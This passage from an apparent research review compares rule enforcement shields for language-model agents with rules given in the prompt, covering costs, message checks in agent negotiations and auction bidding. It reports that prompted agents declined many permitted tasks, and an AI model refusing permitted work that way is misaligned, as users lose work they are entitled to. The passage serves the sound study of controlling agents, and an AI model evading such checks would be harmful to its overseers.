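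Enforcement compares well with telling the agent the rules. When Xiao and colleagues put the rules in the prompt, the agent blocked 94% of forbidden tasks but completed only 64% of permitted ones. On tasks with ten or more rules, it completed 18% of permitted tasks, compared with at least 77% under enforcement. With the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the prompt stopped 45% of forbidden tasks, while the shield stopped 98%. Two of the three authors work at Sponsio Labs, and the shield builds on that company's open-source software, so an independent replication would be valuable.

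The added time and expense varied widely. Kamath and colleagues report that an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B took 480 seconds on average instead of 333. Xiao and colleagues' shield added a median of 0.135 seconds to tasks that took about two seconds. Anand and colleagues' shield requires an extra language model to turn free text into values for the variables, at up to 1.2 cents per task. That model can make mistakes, so the shield is only as reliable as the model's labels.

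### Rules for negotiation

The shields above control one agent at a time, whereas Albayaydh and Zhao applied rules to messages between agents with opposing interests. In their bargaining task, two agents divide 100 units each of goods A and B. Agent 1 values a unit of A at 2 and a unit of B at 1, and agent 2's values are reversed. Their combined value is highest, at 400, when each agent gets all of the good it prefers. An even split of both goods gives 300, or 75% of the maximum.

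A program checks each message against a set of rules before delivery and returns any message that breaks one to its sender. For example, turn numbers must increase by one, the shares of each good must not add up to more than the whole, and the deadline must not change. The table gives the average efficiency of the agreements as a percentage of the best total, with the standard deviation in brackets. Each entry covers 30 negotiations.

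| Model | Free conversation | Fixed message format | Fixed format with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75.3 (10.2) | 75.8 (15.2) | 78.2 (8.3) |
| Llama 4 Scout | 76.1 (9.3) | 83.5 (6.6) | 82.8 (5.8) |

The checks made the results less variable but hardly changed the average, which is unsurprising because an even split breaks none of the rules. Albayaydh and Zhao do not report how often the program rejected a message, so it is unclear whether the rejections reduced the variability. They also did not measure the delay. In a third task, three agents had to agree on a division of jobs. They succeeded in one of 24 attempts, and a programming fault had removed the difference between the conditions.

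They also ran an auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Bidding one's true valuation is always an optimal strategy under this rule. The agent with the highest valuation, 90, won all 30 auctions with each model. Llama 4 Scout bid exactly 90 every time, but Llama 3.1 did so only once and otherwise bid between 75 and 100. Albayaydh and Zhao conclude that the auction's guarantee of truthfulness does not automatically carry over to language models. But the next-highest valuation was 65, and any bid from 75 to 100 wins at the same price against a bid of 65. The inexact bids therefore did not reduce the agent's payoff and were consistent with an equilibrium. Still, the two models played the same game differently, so an analyst cannot assume which equilibrium strategy an agent will follow.

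A brief search found no study that applies module games to deployed language-model agents. The shield by Anand and colleagues uses the most similar method, but its game has a single agent and an environment without goals, and they tested it only on benchmarks. Albayaydh and Zhao consider several agents with goals, but they check individual messages and do not compute equilibria from the rules.
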